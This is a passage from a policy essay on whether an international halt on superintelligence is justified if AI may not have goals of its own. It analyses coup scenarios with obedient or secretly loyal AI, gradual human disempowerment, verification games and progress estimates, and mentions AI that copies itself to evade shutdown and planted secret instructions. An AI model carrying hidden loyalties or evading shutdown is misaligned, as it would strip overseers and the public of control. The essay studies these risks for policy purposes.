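Suppose a government thinks it has a 60% chance of staying independent if it bombs a rival's data centres now, and a 30% chance if it waits until the rival has superintelligence. It might attack even if it had no other reason to want a war. The rival might then retaliate, perhaps with nuclear weapons. If both states stopped development, and each could check that the other had stopped, waiting might leave the government with a 90% chance of staying independent, and it would then have no reason to attack.

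A superintelligence would not need goals to give one country a dangerous advantage over its rivals. MIRI argues that a country that won the race to superintelligence would not keep its advantage, because the AI would end up with the power. But if the AI reliably did what it was told, the country might keep that advantage, and its rivals would have more to fear.

A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people, but it would not by itself make recovery impossible. After a decisive victory by the only side with superintelligence, however, the defeated countries might never regain any influence over their future.

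Governments could try measures short of a halt. MIRI mentions the START nuclear treaties and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as precedents for agreements that limit military power and let states monitor one another. States could also rely on the threat of sabotage, through cyberattacks or, in extreme cases, the destruction of data centres. Barnett and Scher point out that, for such threats to work, each AI project must be secure enough to keep out terrorists but open enough for rival governments to see its progress and damage it. They rate the risk of war under this arrangement as high.

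The low risk of war expected under a halt depends on most states complying, because MIRI's treaty would allow military strikes on a country that persisted in building superintelligence. States would worry that rivals were cheating instead of worrying about their progress, which is an improvement only if inspectors can usually show that nobody is cheating.

### Seizure of power with an obedient AI

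Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. In Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine what might happen if AI could replace these people. They focus on systems that surpass the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, hacking and strategic planning. They estimate that by 2030 an AI company could probably run millions or billions of such systems, if each was as efficient as a human brain.

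In one scenario, an army under pressure from a rival buys robots to replace its soldiers. The designers tell the robots to obey the law and the head of state, but don't specify which takes priority if the two conflict. The head of state then orders the robots to surround the parliament. Forethought notes that a coup may need only a few battalions if other forces don't intervene.

An AI company's chief executive might take a less visible route to power. He could replace human researchers with obedient AI and order it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would pass the loyalty on to later ones, which would eventually run the army's robots and communications. He could also keep the company's best systems to himself and use them to hack into military robots or design new weapons.

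Secret loyalty requires an AI that holds an aim for a long time, although a person chose the aim. Secret loyalty would therefore still be possible if AI never developed goals of its own, but not if AI could not keep any aim from one task to the next. Open loyalty and exclusive access require only that the AI obey.

Anthropic's experiment with planted secret instructions is better evidence for secret loyalty than for hidden aims that arise unprompted, because a would-be dictator would also plant the instructions. But in 2025 Forethought considered such deception basic and easy to discover, and thought it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing.

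A dictatorship of this kind could be permanent. People can usually bring down a ruler by striking, refusing orders or rebelling, but a ruler with an AI workforce could ignore the strikes and crush the rebellion. He could also replace the people who had helped him. If his country was far ahead in AI, he might control the rest of the world too. Forethought thinks coup leaders could stay in power indefinitely, because AI could go on pursuing their aims.

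This outcome meets both parts of the test in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* for everyone except the ruler and perhaps a few allies. It is compatible with MIRI's judgement that humanity would survive, but it undermines the claim that takeover is more irreversible. Recovery might still be possible if a rival state kept comparable AI or the ruler chose to give up power, but neither would depend on the people he ruled.

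*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues more generally that if an AI is powerful enough to dominate humanity and shares human goals, whoever controls it can dominate humanity too. Plausibly, no person can be trusted with that much power, so making AI obedient would shift the danger from the AI to the people who control it.

Forethought nevertheless recommends safeguards rather than a halt. It proposes that developers forbid their AI systems to help with coups, let outsiders audit those systems for secret loyalties, and share powerful models with several independent groups. Governments would buy military AI from more than one supplier and prevent any single person from controlling enough of it to seize power. Forethought believes these measures could reduce the risk to very low levels if work on them starts now.

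This confidence seems high, given the problems Forethought itself describes. A powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards before seizing power. If one company were far ahead, outside auditors might have no AI good enough to find anything hidden in its systems. Sharing powerful models would also give terrorists more places to steal them from, although the models need not be shared with the public.

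The safeguards also conflict with the idea that the safest AI is one that simply obeys, because an AI that does whatever its owner says cannot provide them. Forethought wants military AI to refuse some orders even when a leader insists that they are legal, as a soldier might. Developers could build in a rule that the AI must follow the law even against its user's wishes.

A halt would prevent this kind of coup by keeping the necessary systems from existing, but it would bring some authoritarian risks of its own. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this but think the present course is riskier. MIRI considers the risk of authoritarian lock-in relatively low if countries build the mechanisms for a halt together. It adds that if a halt comes only after one country has gained a decisive lead, that country could use the restrictions to keep everyone else weak.

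### How people could lose influence without anyone taking it

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose control even if nobody tried to take it, because people and institutions would keep finding good reasons to rely on AI.

People influence large institutions deliberately, such as by voting or boycotting a company, but also without intending to. For example, someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn a living by producing it, and because the customer has earned money too. Governments and companies need people to work and spend, so they have some reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content.

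The economy depends heavily on people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and people moved into others, but AI that can do nearly all mental work might leave them no other work to move into. A company that kept its human staff would have higher costs than its competitors, and one that checked every decision its AI made would be slower. Employers also have less reason to train people for jobs that AI may soon do, which makes people less able to compete for those jobs.

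Early economic gains could be misleading. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has automated every task. People might become richer for years while losing their bargaining power. In the milder outcome, they live comfortably on investments or state payments but no longer influence what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI businesses outbid them for land and energy until they cannot afford necessities.

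*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that this could begin before AI works alone. Workers would first compete with people who use AI. Those people could win by producing more, even if their work reflected human values less well, and more of the economy would then depend on such work.

The state would also need people less. Governments that get most of their revenue from taxing wages have a reason to maintain schools and listen to voters. Kulveit and colleagues compare governments funded by AI profits to those of oil-rich countries, which can often afford to ignore their citizens. AI could also replace the police officers and soldiers who might otherwise refuse to fire on a crowd. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI to draft and explain laws, and voters would struggle to tell what their representatives had decided.

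Culture shapes what people want. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas as things that spread from person to person. A belief that destroys its followers usually dies out with them, which has always limited how harmful a successful belief can be. If AI systems write, recommend and repeat most of what people read, an idea could keep spreading even as it ruined its human followers.

Something similar has already happened on a small scale. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, hostile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, and later models were trained on them. A few lines of prompting could then make other companies' models adopt the same character. Sydney did little harm, and its spread can be explained without assuming that it wanted to spread.

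Kulveit and colleagues think a loss of influence in one area would weaken people in the others. A company that profits from replacing its workers can spend the money lobbying against rules that would protect them. A remedy in one area can also weaken people in another. If the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income, people no longer starve, but they rely for that income on a government that no longer needs them.

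Throughout this process, each AI could be doing exactly what its user asked, so a proof that AI would never have goals would barely weaken the argument.

### Objections to gradual disempowerment

Davidson takes the danger of coups seriously but doubts much of this argument. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes, he argues that the convincing versions either require misaligned AI or end with a few people holding all the power. He reasons that if machines earn no wages, the income they produce goes to their human owners. AI could invest the owners' money for them, and governments could tax any income that AI did earn. Human customers would still decide which films and books made money.

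He finds it especially hard to see how the presidents of the United States and China, or the heads of AI companies, would lose power if their AI were well aligned. They would have truthful advisers to warn them, and only a few dozen people would have to cooperate. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

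Ownership may protect people less than Davidson assumes. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which held most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. Owners also rely on a state to enforce their property rights, and a state that needs nothing from them could stop enforcing those rights. But the aristocrats lost power to other people, so the example supports Davidson's view that somebody would remain in charge.

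Davidson also gives a stronger version of the argument. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies in several competing regions, and customers who prefer AI that flatters them to AI that warns them. People gradually decide that machines may use resources for their own purposes and that the distant future does not matter. This is a plausible account of how everyone might lose power without any AI seeking it, but it assumes that the machines have preferences. If they have none, their owners can still tell them to stop.

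Davidson's main objection matters less to the question of a halt than it seems to. Even if he is right, most people permanently lose their influence while a small elite keeps it. This resembles the dictatorship Forethought describes, except that nobody planned it, so rules against coups would do little to prevent it.

Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways for people's loss of influence to reinforce itself, but none for people to notice and resist it. He argues that people respond to what they believe about a technology as well as to what it does. Customers who think a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and workers who expect AI to make them useless might organise long before it does. He calls the resulting upheaval a "social singularity" and thinks it could slow, divert or reverse the spread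 of AI.

Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and reply that AI could make protest less effective and that those who resist using AI will lose to those who don't. This reply is more persuasive about the later stages than the earlier ones, because people have considerable power to resist while employers still need workers and governments still need soldiers. Jedlička's point makes it less likely that people will become irrelevant without conflict, but the conflict he expects could also do great damage.

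Davidson would leave most of the work on this problem until later. Because the process is gradual, people will understand it better once it starts, and they will have powerful AI to help. But rising wages and cheap services might hide the problem during the years when it would be easiest to fix. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts the danger as permanent only when people lose the means of changing course. Kulveit and colleagues show how those means could weaken, but not that they would disappear for good.

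### Whether a halt would preserve human influence

Kulveit and colleagues propose measures short of a halt. Governments could track how many decisions AI makes, require people to oversee the important ones, and tax AI revenue to support human work. They could also speed up democratic processes or give citizens AI delegates to argue for their interests. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also focuses most of its remedy on how society adopts AI and whether people can still meet their basic needs, since no single system causes the harm.

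Kulveit and colleagues expect direct limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps. The more a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to evade it, and a country that protects its workers may fall behind countries that don't. An international halt would address this competition between countries better than a national tax could. If the halt began before AI could do most people's jobs, employers and governments everywhere would still need people. MIRI also argues that a long halt would give societies time to adapt to widespread disruption at work.

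But a halt on development would not stop adoption. Under MIRI's agreement, companies could keep using existing models, and Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence through many small changes, without any single great advance in AI. The more capable models are when a halt begins, the less the halt would protect people from being replaced.

Gradual disempowerment also affects when a halt could safely end. Even if researchers learned to make AI perfectly obedient and governments learned to prevent its misuse, people could start losing influence as soon as companies resumed development. A government that joined a halt to prevent this would want to know how people could keep their influence once nobody needed their work. According to Kulveit and colleagues, no one has a concrete and plausible plan for that.

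## How much urgency remains if the claim about goals is weakened

A government deciding whether to halt AI development now would want to know how likely an irreversible catastrophe is, how much harder a halt would become if it waited, and whether a less drastic measure would work. Doubt about AI having goals makes catastrophe seem less likely and less drastic measures more promising, but it has much less effect on the argument against waiting.

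### The probability of an irreversible catastrophe

Suppose someone builds superintelligence. Let *g* be the probability that it has coherent goals of its own, *m* the risk of an irreversible catastrophe if it does, and *n* the risk if it does not. The total risk is then

*g* × *m* + (1 − *g*) × *n*.

The figures below are illustrative, not estimates. Someone who accepts all of MIRI's argument except the premise about goals might set *m* at 95%, while someone who thinks alignment is manageable might set it at 20%. In both cases *n* is 5%, to cover disasters such as a permanent dictatorship or an engineered pandemic that nobody survives.

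| Chance of coherent goals (*g*) | Total risk if *m* is 95% | Total risk if *m* is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 19% |
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 23% | 8% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 6% |

If *m* is 95%, the total risk exceeds the 10% that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable as long as the chance that AI has goals is above about 6%. A reader who thinks MIRI is probably wrong about goals could therefore still estimate a higher risk than MIRI's policy researchers would accept.

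If *m* is 20%, the total reaches 10% only when the chance of goals is at least one third. For someone who thinks alignment is tractable, the case for a halt therefore depends more on AI having goals, because the total becomes alarming only if goals are fairly likely. For a pessimist about alignment, even a small chance of goals adds a great deal of risk.

The choice of *n* can matter just as much. If *n* were 10% or more, and goals did not make AI safer, the total would be at least 10% however unlikely AI was to have goals. Someone convinced by Forethought's account of AI-enabled coups might well choose a figure that high.

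The formula also treats goals as either present or absent. Someone who expects users to give AI systems open-ended tasks lasting years should not rate those systems as low-risk just because a person chose the task.

### What the 10% standard should count

Scher and colleagues state their 10% standard in terms of extinction, but in their conclusion they apply it to "catastrophic outcomes". Barnett and Scher list misuse and war alongside loss of control as sources of catastrophe. Yet neither war nor misuse necessarily leads to extinction. A war might kill a hundred thousand people or end civilisation, and misuse might mean an expensive cyberattack or a plague with no survivors. Humanity could recover from most events in these ranges.

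Only irreversible events count toward *n*. Suppose AI brings a 20% chance of a major war or attack, and one in ten such events is irreversible. These events would then add 2 percentage points to *n*, rather than 20. If nothing else contributed to *n*, the chance that AI has goals would have to be about 9% for the total to reach 10% if *m* is 95%, and about 44% if *m* is 20%.

A permanent dictatorship is harder to classify. Someone who cares only about extinction would exclude it from *n*, but someone who cares about humanity's control of its future would include it.

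In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom objects to the standard itself because it ignores what people lose by waiting. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building it to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, rather than to Russian roulette.

His simplest calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it with a risk *x* of killing everyone would therefore raise life expectancy if

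(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. At a 10% risk, people could expect 1,260 more years on average. The result depends heavily on the promised benefit. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the cut-off would fall to 33%.

A gamble that meets the cut-off raises average life expectancy, but that doesn't make it acceptable. A heart patient can refuse surgery, but most people would have no say in whether a company launched superintelligence. The calculation also compares an immediate launch with never launching. A temporary halt would give up only the years it lasted, and Bostrom uses a more detailed model for that choice. Still, he is right that the 10% standard cannot settle the matter alone, because a halt has drawbacks whether or not AI has goals.

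### Whether something cheaper would work

A halt would still leave some risk. A secret project might succeed anyway, states might go to war over enforcement, or a government might abuse its new surveillance powers. Bostrom warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. A fair comparison is between the risk under a halt and the risk under the best alternative.

Suppose, again for illustration, that a halt would leave a 4% risk of irreversible catastrophe. Suppose also that cheaper measures, such as guarding models against theft and sharing control of them among several groups, would reduce *n* from 5% to 2% but do nothing about *m*. If *m* is 95%, the advantage of a halt depends strongly on the chance of goals:

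| Chance of coherent goals (*g*) | Risk with cheaper measures | Risk with a halt | Advantage of a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90% | 4% | 86 points |
| 20% | 21% | 4% | 17 points |
| 5% | 7% | 4% | 3 points |

A reader who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will have goals might reasonably decide that three percentage points of risk do not justify stopping AI development everywhere. If the chance is 20%, the less drastic measures barely help, because goals account for 19 of the original 23 points of risk. So a reader can think AI is unlikely to have goals and still find that most of the danger comes from that possibility.

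Measures short of a halt might also reduce *m*, which would further weaken the case for a halt. Scher and colleagues doubt that they would reduce it enough. They argue that licensing cannot make superintelligence safe, because regulators do not know how to align it either. That objection is much weaker if there are no goals to align. A regulator could then concentrate on who had access to a system and what it was allowed to control, which are more familiar problems.

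### Why waiting could make a halt harder

MIRI says a "wait and see" approach is probably not survivable, because nobody can predict when developers will reach superintelligence. The warning about survival depends on MIRI's argument about goals, but its researchers have another argument against waiting that would hold even if every AI system were perfectly obedient.

The argument starts from the falling amount of computation needed to train a model of a given capability. If that amount falls threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take about 3.7 × 10^22 in three years.

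If research continued for three years before a halt began, inspectors would also have to look for individual chips rather than data centres. The proposed limit of 16 H100s for an unmonitored cluster would have to fall to about 0.6 of an H100 to give the same assurance. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers could eventually become dangerous, and they think monitoring those would be wrong even if it were possible.

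Most newer estimates put the rate higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines models' scores on many tests into one measure of ability, gives a central figure of six. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives a best guess of ten. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found rates between 16 and 60 for models released from 2023 to 2025, though its author, Scher, expects about 20 for the following year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a lower range of two to six.

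| Estimate | Yearly reduction in computing needed | Range | Operations needed in three years for what takes 10^24 today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure used by Scher and colleagues | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | 3.7 × 10^22 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 1× to 50× | 4.6 × 10^21 |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 2× to 50× | 10^21 |
| MIRI, December 2025 | 20× | 2× to 200× | 1.3 × 10^20 |

The ranges are not strictly comparable, because the researchers calculated them differently. But under the last three estimates, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take fewer than 10^22 within three years, and MIRI's proposed agreement would let anyone train it without approval.

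The largest training runs have probably already passed 10^26 operations. If the computation needed to match a given model falls threefold each year, someone could match those models with 10^22 operations in a little over eight years. If it falls tenfold each year, that would take four years.

### How far to trust the estimates

These figures are uncertain because companies publish little about how they train their models, so researchers often have only a few models to compare. Some calculations also assume that every company has equally good methods at any given time, which is false. Epoch AI reports a criticism that correcting this assumption could make one estimated rate as much as nine times slower.

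Some of the measured progress may also depend on larger training runs. Some methods save little computing in small models but a great deal in large ones, so the savings grow as companies build larger models, even if nobody invents anything new. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes of this kind, including the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In the paper's experiments, the transformer's advantage over an older design grew from about 6 times at 10^15 operations to 26 times at 3 × 10^16.

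This weakens the argument against waiting, because a secret laboratory with few chips would miss much of the benefit. It also suggests that a halt limiting the size of training runs would slow progress. But the researchers experimented on small models and extrapolated to models about 100,000 times larger. Epoch AI adds that models improved over the past year without training runs growing much, which it thinks is easier to explain by better data, and a small laboratory could use better data too.

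A small model can also learn from the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation. An early example kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the computing. Distillation reduces the computing needed to copy existing abilities, but Epoch AI notes that it does not let developers go beyond the best model they already have. The fastest estimates would therefore matter less for a halt that began before anyone had built a dangerous model. If a halt began afterwards, those estimates would be the relevant ones, because people would be copying dangerous abilities that already existed.

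### Steps that cannot be undone

Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) gives the fullest version of the argument against waiting. Barnett lists fifteen developments that could make governments lose their ability to restrain AI. He considers six of them difficult to reverse and another five almost impossible to reverse, including more efficient training methods and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model.

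A leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. The parameters of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Once a dangerous model existed, its developer could delete it but could not prove to other governments that no copies remained. Those governments would then have to control every small cluster that could run it.

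Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause large-scale harm, help build a system that could, or become capable of either after modification. This definition doesn't require the model to have goals, so a model that designed biological weapons when told to would qualify. The item on his list that comes closest to requiring goals is the release of AI that can copy itself and evade attempts to shut it down, but a person could tell a system to do that.

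Barnett's argument supports preparation more directly than it supports an immediate halt. He recommends that governments track AI chips, require new chips to report their location, keep chip manufacturing in a few places and make companies disclose what their models can do. He believes these steps would cost relatively little and says they are not a halt. MIRI thinks the ability to shut down AI would also help with lesser problems, such as a widespread internet slowdown caused by AI systems stuck in loops with one another.

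These steps are attractive to someone who is unsure about goals because waiting can also be useful. Researchers might learn whether highly capable systems develop lasting aims, and a government that had kept the option of a halt could act on what they found. Barnett replies that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, so the evidence may arrive too late. That is a good reason to begin preparing now, but it supports halting now only if the next generation of models has a substantial chance of being dangerous, which depends partly on whether those models will have goals.

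### How long a halt would need to last

MIRI expects that aligning superintelligence could take several generations of researchers. If alignment is not the obstacle, the strongest reason for a halt that long disappears, although the other dangers might still justify a halt of some years.

Bostrom's model of timing gives a sense of how much the chance that AI has goals could matter. In his model, safety improves during a delay, but people continue to die of other causes. He finds that the best delay is usually less than ten years. It is longer if the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly, or if people care less about benefits in the distant future. But if waiting hardly improves safety, he usually favours launching sooner.

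Suppose developers could launch superintelligence today, and each year of safety work removed a tenth of the remaining risk. If people had an average of 40 years left to live, about one in forty would die during each year of delay. With the total risk at about 19%, another year of safety work would reduce it by about two percentage points. But ordinary deaths during that year would reduce a person's chance of living to see a successful launch by about the same amount, so further delay would gain nothing.

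If *m* is 95% and *n* is 5%, someone who puts the chance that AI has goals at 95% would wait about fifteen years under these assumptions. At 20% they would wait about two years, and at 5% they would not wait at all.

This calculation treats every irreversible catastrophe as the death of everyone and counts only people alive now. A person who also values future generations would accept a longer delay to protect them. Bostrom warns in his introduction to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he has left out other considerations affecting the best date, including how to minimise the risk of extinction.

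The answer also depends on how quickly safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan gives an example in which the most advanced model is about 57 times more dangerous than regulators allow. If a company devoted all its computing to safety, reducing the danger to the permitted level would take about 17 months at the productivity Gan assumes, but about 14 years if safety research were a tenth as productive.

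Gan is concerned with misalignment, so doubt about goals would lower the estimated danger in this example. If a regulator thought goals were a tenth as likely and lowered its estimate in proportion, researchers would need to halve the danger about three fewer times. This would shorten the halt by only ten months if safety research were as productive as Gan assumes, but by eight years if it were a tenth as productive.

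Solving a research problem would not end a halt justified by dangers other than misalignment. A government can restrict access to powerful models fairly quickly, but it has to maintain those restrictions for as long as somebody might misuse the models. Preserving people's influence in an automated economy could take longer than solving alignment. If alignment were no longer one of the reasons for the halt, the halt might therefore be much shorter, or it might last just as long for political reasons.

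*AI 2040*, from the nonprofit AI Futures Project, proposes a delay with a definite end. It describes a world in which the United States and China postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, with a pause in frontier development from 2035 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project's researchers think people can slow superintelligence's arrival but cannot prevent it. *A short summary of AI 2040* gives a reason not to extend such a pause indefinitely: each additional year gives someone more time to build superintelligence in secret.

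Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes a related problem, which is that if countries keep accumulating chips during a pause, a country that breaks the agreement can advance faster than it could have at the start. In Gan's example, a country six months behind its rival would need 12 months to catch up if it broke the agreement at the start, but less than six if it did so two years later. The rival would have less time to respond, so both countries would need to spend more on monitoring. The agreement would stop being worth that cost after about 19 months, or about 32 months if monitoring were half as expensive. Gan chose these numbers to illustrate the problem, not to predict how long a real agreement would last.

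Scher and colleagues would let countries keep their monitored chips, which makes the agreement cheaper but allows a country that abandons it to resume development quickly. They estimate that if countries dismantled their chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding could take a decade or more. A halt intended to last for decades might require this dismantling, while a halt of a few years might not.

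## Whether rival states would still have reason to agree

A halt of any length works only if rival states keep to it. The premise that AI will have goals gives them a simple reason to. A misaligned superintelligence would kill its builders along with everyone else, so no country could win a race to build one. Barnett and Scher list this claim among the main assumptions of their agenda.

Scher (2025) contrasts superintelligence with nuclear weapons in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk whose slides his MIRI colleagues had not reviewed. Nuclear weapons give a country an advantage over its opponents, but he calls superintelligence "self-destructive".

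If superintelligence does what it is told, the first country to build it might gain decisive power over the rest. That country would still have to turn its technical lead into power, which Barnett and Scher list as one of the difficulties of a US national project. But the chance of success would tempt every government that could try, and each would fear that a rival might build it first.

### A race between two states

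Suppose two states must each decide whether to build superintelligence. Winning the race is worth 10 to a state and losing it is worth −10. If neither builds, both get 0. A catastrophe that destroys everyone is worth −100 to each. Let *q* be the chance that building ends in such a catastrophe, whether one state builds or both do. If both build and there is no catastrophe, each has an even chance of winning. These numbers are illustrative.

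A state that builds alone can expect

(1 − *q*) × 10 + *q* × (−100) = 10 − 110*q*.

The same method gives the state's expected result in the other cases:

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains itself | 0 | −10 − 90*q* |
| State builds | 10 − 110*q* | −100*q* |

If its rival holds back, a state gains by building only when 10 − 110*q* is above zero, so mutual restraint is stable only if *q* is more than 1/11, or about 9%. If the rival is already building, joining the race is the better choice for any *q* below 1, because a catastrophe would destroy the state either way, and without a catastrophe an even chance of winning is better than certain defeat.

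When *q* is above zero but below 1/11, the two states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by building, regardless of what the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had built. At a *q* of 5%, for example, a state that builds alone expects 4.5. If both build, each expects −5, compared with 0 if neither does.

When *q* is above 1/11, the two states are in an assurance game, in which each prefers to hold back only if it is confident that the other will too. A high risk of catastrophe is therefore not enough to prevent a race. Even when *q* is 50%, a state whose rival is building expects a payoff of −50 if it also builds and −55 if it doesn't.

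The threshold of 1/11 depends on how much governments think they could win. If winning were worth 50 instead of 10, mutual restraint would be stable only if *q* were more than one third. Scher warns that the perceived benefits of AI could be very large. He notes that the market for CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, was worth around $10 billion when countries agreed to ban them, whereas Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion in August 2025. These figures are not directly comparable, but governments would clearly be giving up more with AI.

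Doubt about goals matters so much here because *q* includes only catastrophes that also ruin the winner. These include an accident that kills everyone or a pandemic started by terrorists with a stolen model, but not a dictatorship that the winner imposes on everyone else, since that is part of what it means to lose the race. Someone who rejects the premise that AI will have goals could therefore think superintelligence is a terrible danger to humanity and still expect governments to race for it.

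Governments also act on their own estimates of *q*, which may differ. Suppose one government puts it at 5% and the other at 50%. The less worried government will build, and the more worried one will join the race in response, even though it thinks a disaster is as likely as not. To prevent this, advocates of a halt would have to convince both governments.

The game leaves out the possibility that a second project might make catastrophe more likely, since competing developers have less time for safety work. This could give rival states a reason to agree. If *q* were 20% with one builder, joining would no longer be worthwhile once the second project raised it above 28%. But this reason also depends partly on goals, because obedient systems would need less of that safety work.

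### How much each side needs to know about the other

Verification, meaning each side's checks that the other is keeping an agreement, matters in both games. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state gains by cheating even if it is certain its rival will comply, so inspectors need to make cheating worse than complying. Suppose *q* is 5%, and a state caught building has to abandon its project and suffers sanctions worth −5. Cheating becomes worse than complying once the chance of getting caught passes about 47%. Without any penalty, the state would lose nothing by trying.

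In an assurance game, a state might build because it fears its rival is already building in secret. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance of this. If *q* is 20%, the state expects −8.4 if it complies and −14.4 if it builds, so it should comply. If *q* is 10%, it expects −5.7 if it complies and −3.7 if it builds, so the same suspicion would lead it to break the agreement.

In general, a state should comply only if it puts the chance that its rival is cheating below (11*q* − 1) / 10*q*.

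| Chance of catastrophe (*q*) | Result of building alone | Result if both build | Result of staying out while the rival builds | Suspicion of cheating at which complying stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 | −5 | −14.5 | Complying never pays without penalties |
| 10% | −1 | −10 | −19 | 10% |
| 20% | −12 | −20 | −28 | 60% |
| 50% | −45 | −50 | −55 | 90% |
| 90% | −89 | −90 | −91 | 99% |

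Governments that accepted MIRI's argument could therefore keep an agreement even if they deeply distrusted each other. Governments that doubted AI would have goals would need much better inspections, or penalties severe enough to deter cheating, to keep the same agreement.

Scher is fairly confident that inspectors could find large data centres, but less sure about smaller ones. An H100 chip uses about as much electricity as an average home, so a site with 50,000 of these chips uses as much as a sizeable town. He also estimates that only about three factories make the main processor in AI chips, so inspectors could track what leaves them.

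Once inspectors had found the chips, they would have to check what the owners were doing with them. One approach is to limit how quickly groups of chips can exchange data. The chips could still run existing models, but training a large new one across several groups would be very inefficient. Inspectors could also repeat a sample of a data centre's work to see whether it matched the owner's records. The chips could report what they were doing, but a government that owned them might tamper with them. Scher says research on these methods is at an early stage, and he considers the ban on AI research a weak point of the plan because it would be hard to verify. Inspections of this quality might satisfy governments that put *q* at 50%, but probably not governments that put it at 10%.

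An agreement would also have to include more than two states. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to bring in nearly everyone else, either by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses or by threatening sanctions. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar bargain, in which countries that forgo nuclear weapons can still use nuclear power.

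### Fear of a rival's dominance

A government that expects AI to be perfectly obedient might still want an agreement because it fears losing the race. If *q* is zero in the game above, a race with even odds is worth 0 on average, the same as mutual restraint. But a government may think it would lose much more if a rival dominated it than it would gain by dominating the rival. If both states value losing at −50, the race is worth −20 to each, and both would prefer that nobody built superintelligence.

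A country that believes it is ahead is harder to persuade to halt. If it has an 80% chance of winning, winning is worth 10 and losing is worth −10, a race with obedient AI is worth 6 to it, so it has no reason to agree. If losing is worth −50, the same race is worth −2, and even the leader would be slightly better off with an agreement.

This fear of domination gives states a reason to sign but not necessarily to comply. With obedient AI, a state still gains 10 by building while its rival complies. The fear also means that less suspicion of cheating is enough to make compliance a bad choice. At a *q* of 20%, a state should comply if it puts the chance of its rival cheating below 60% when losing is worth −10, but below 33% when losing is worth −50.

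The history of nuclear arms control is somewhat encouraging. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to reduce their arsenals and stop certain kinds of testing, even though each country's weapons served its own purposes and neither country needed to believe that the weapons would turn on their owners. But each side already had enough weapons to devastate the other, so neither was giving up a realistic chance of decisive victory. A halt on superintelligence might require states to give up such a chance. Scher uses these treaties only to show that governments have done similar things before, and he does not claim that a halt would be easy.

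### Deterrence by sabotage

States that do not trust each other enough to sign a treaty could still restrain each other with threats. Barnett and Scher compare their Threat of Sabotage scenario to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, an idea from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang.

The threat of sabotage deters a state from building superintelligence if it makes building worth less, on average, than not building. Suppose AI is perfectly obedient, so that *q* is zero, and a successful lone project is worth 10 to its owner while a wrecked one is worth −5. Building then has a negative expected value once the chance of successful sabotage exceeds two thirds. A government might sabotage a rival's project because it fears what the AI would do or what the rival would do with it, so deterrence does not depend on AI having goals.

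Barnett and Scher doubt the arrangement would stay stable. Countries can probably see and damage their rivals' projects now, because training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips. If future projects needed far fewer chips, they would be easier to hide and harder to destroy. Barnett and Scher also ask whether sabotage would provoke further escalation, and how long a country would take to reach a given level of AI from different starting points. If it could do so quickly, sabotage would not delay it for long.

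They still think governments might move from a standoff to an agreement with inspections if those governments could credibly promise to share the benefits of AI or not to attack each other. A standoff would at least give governments time to negotiate, although a crisis during that time could end in war.

### What the United States and China have said

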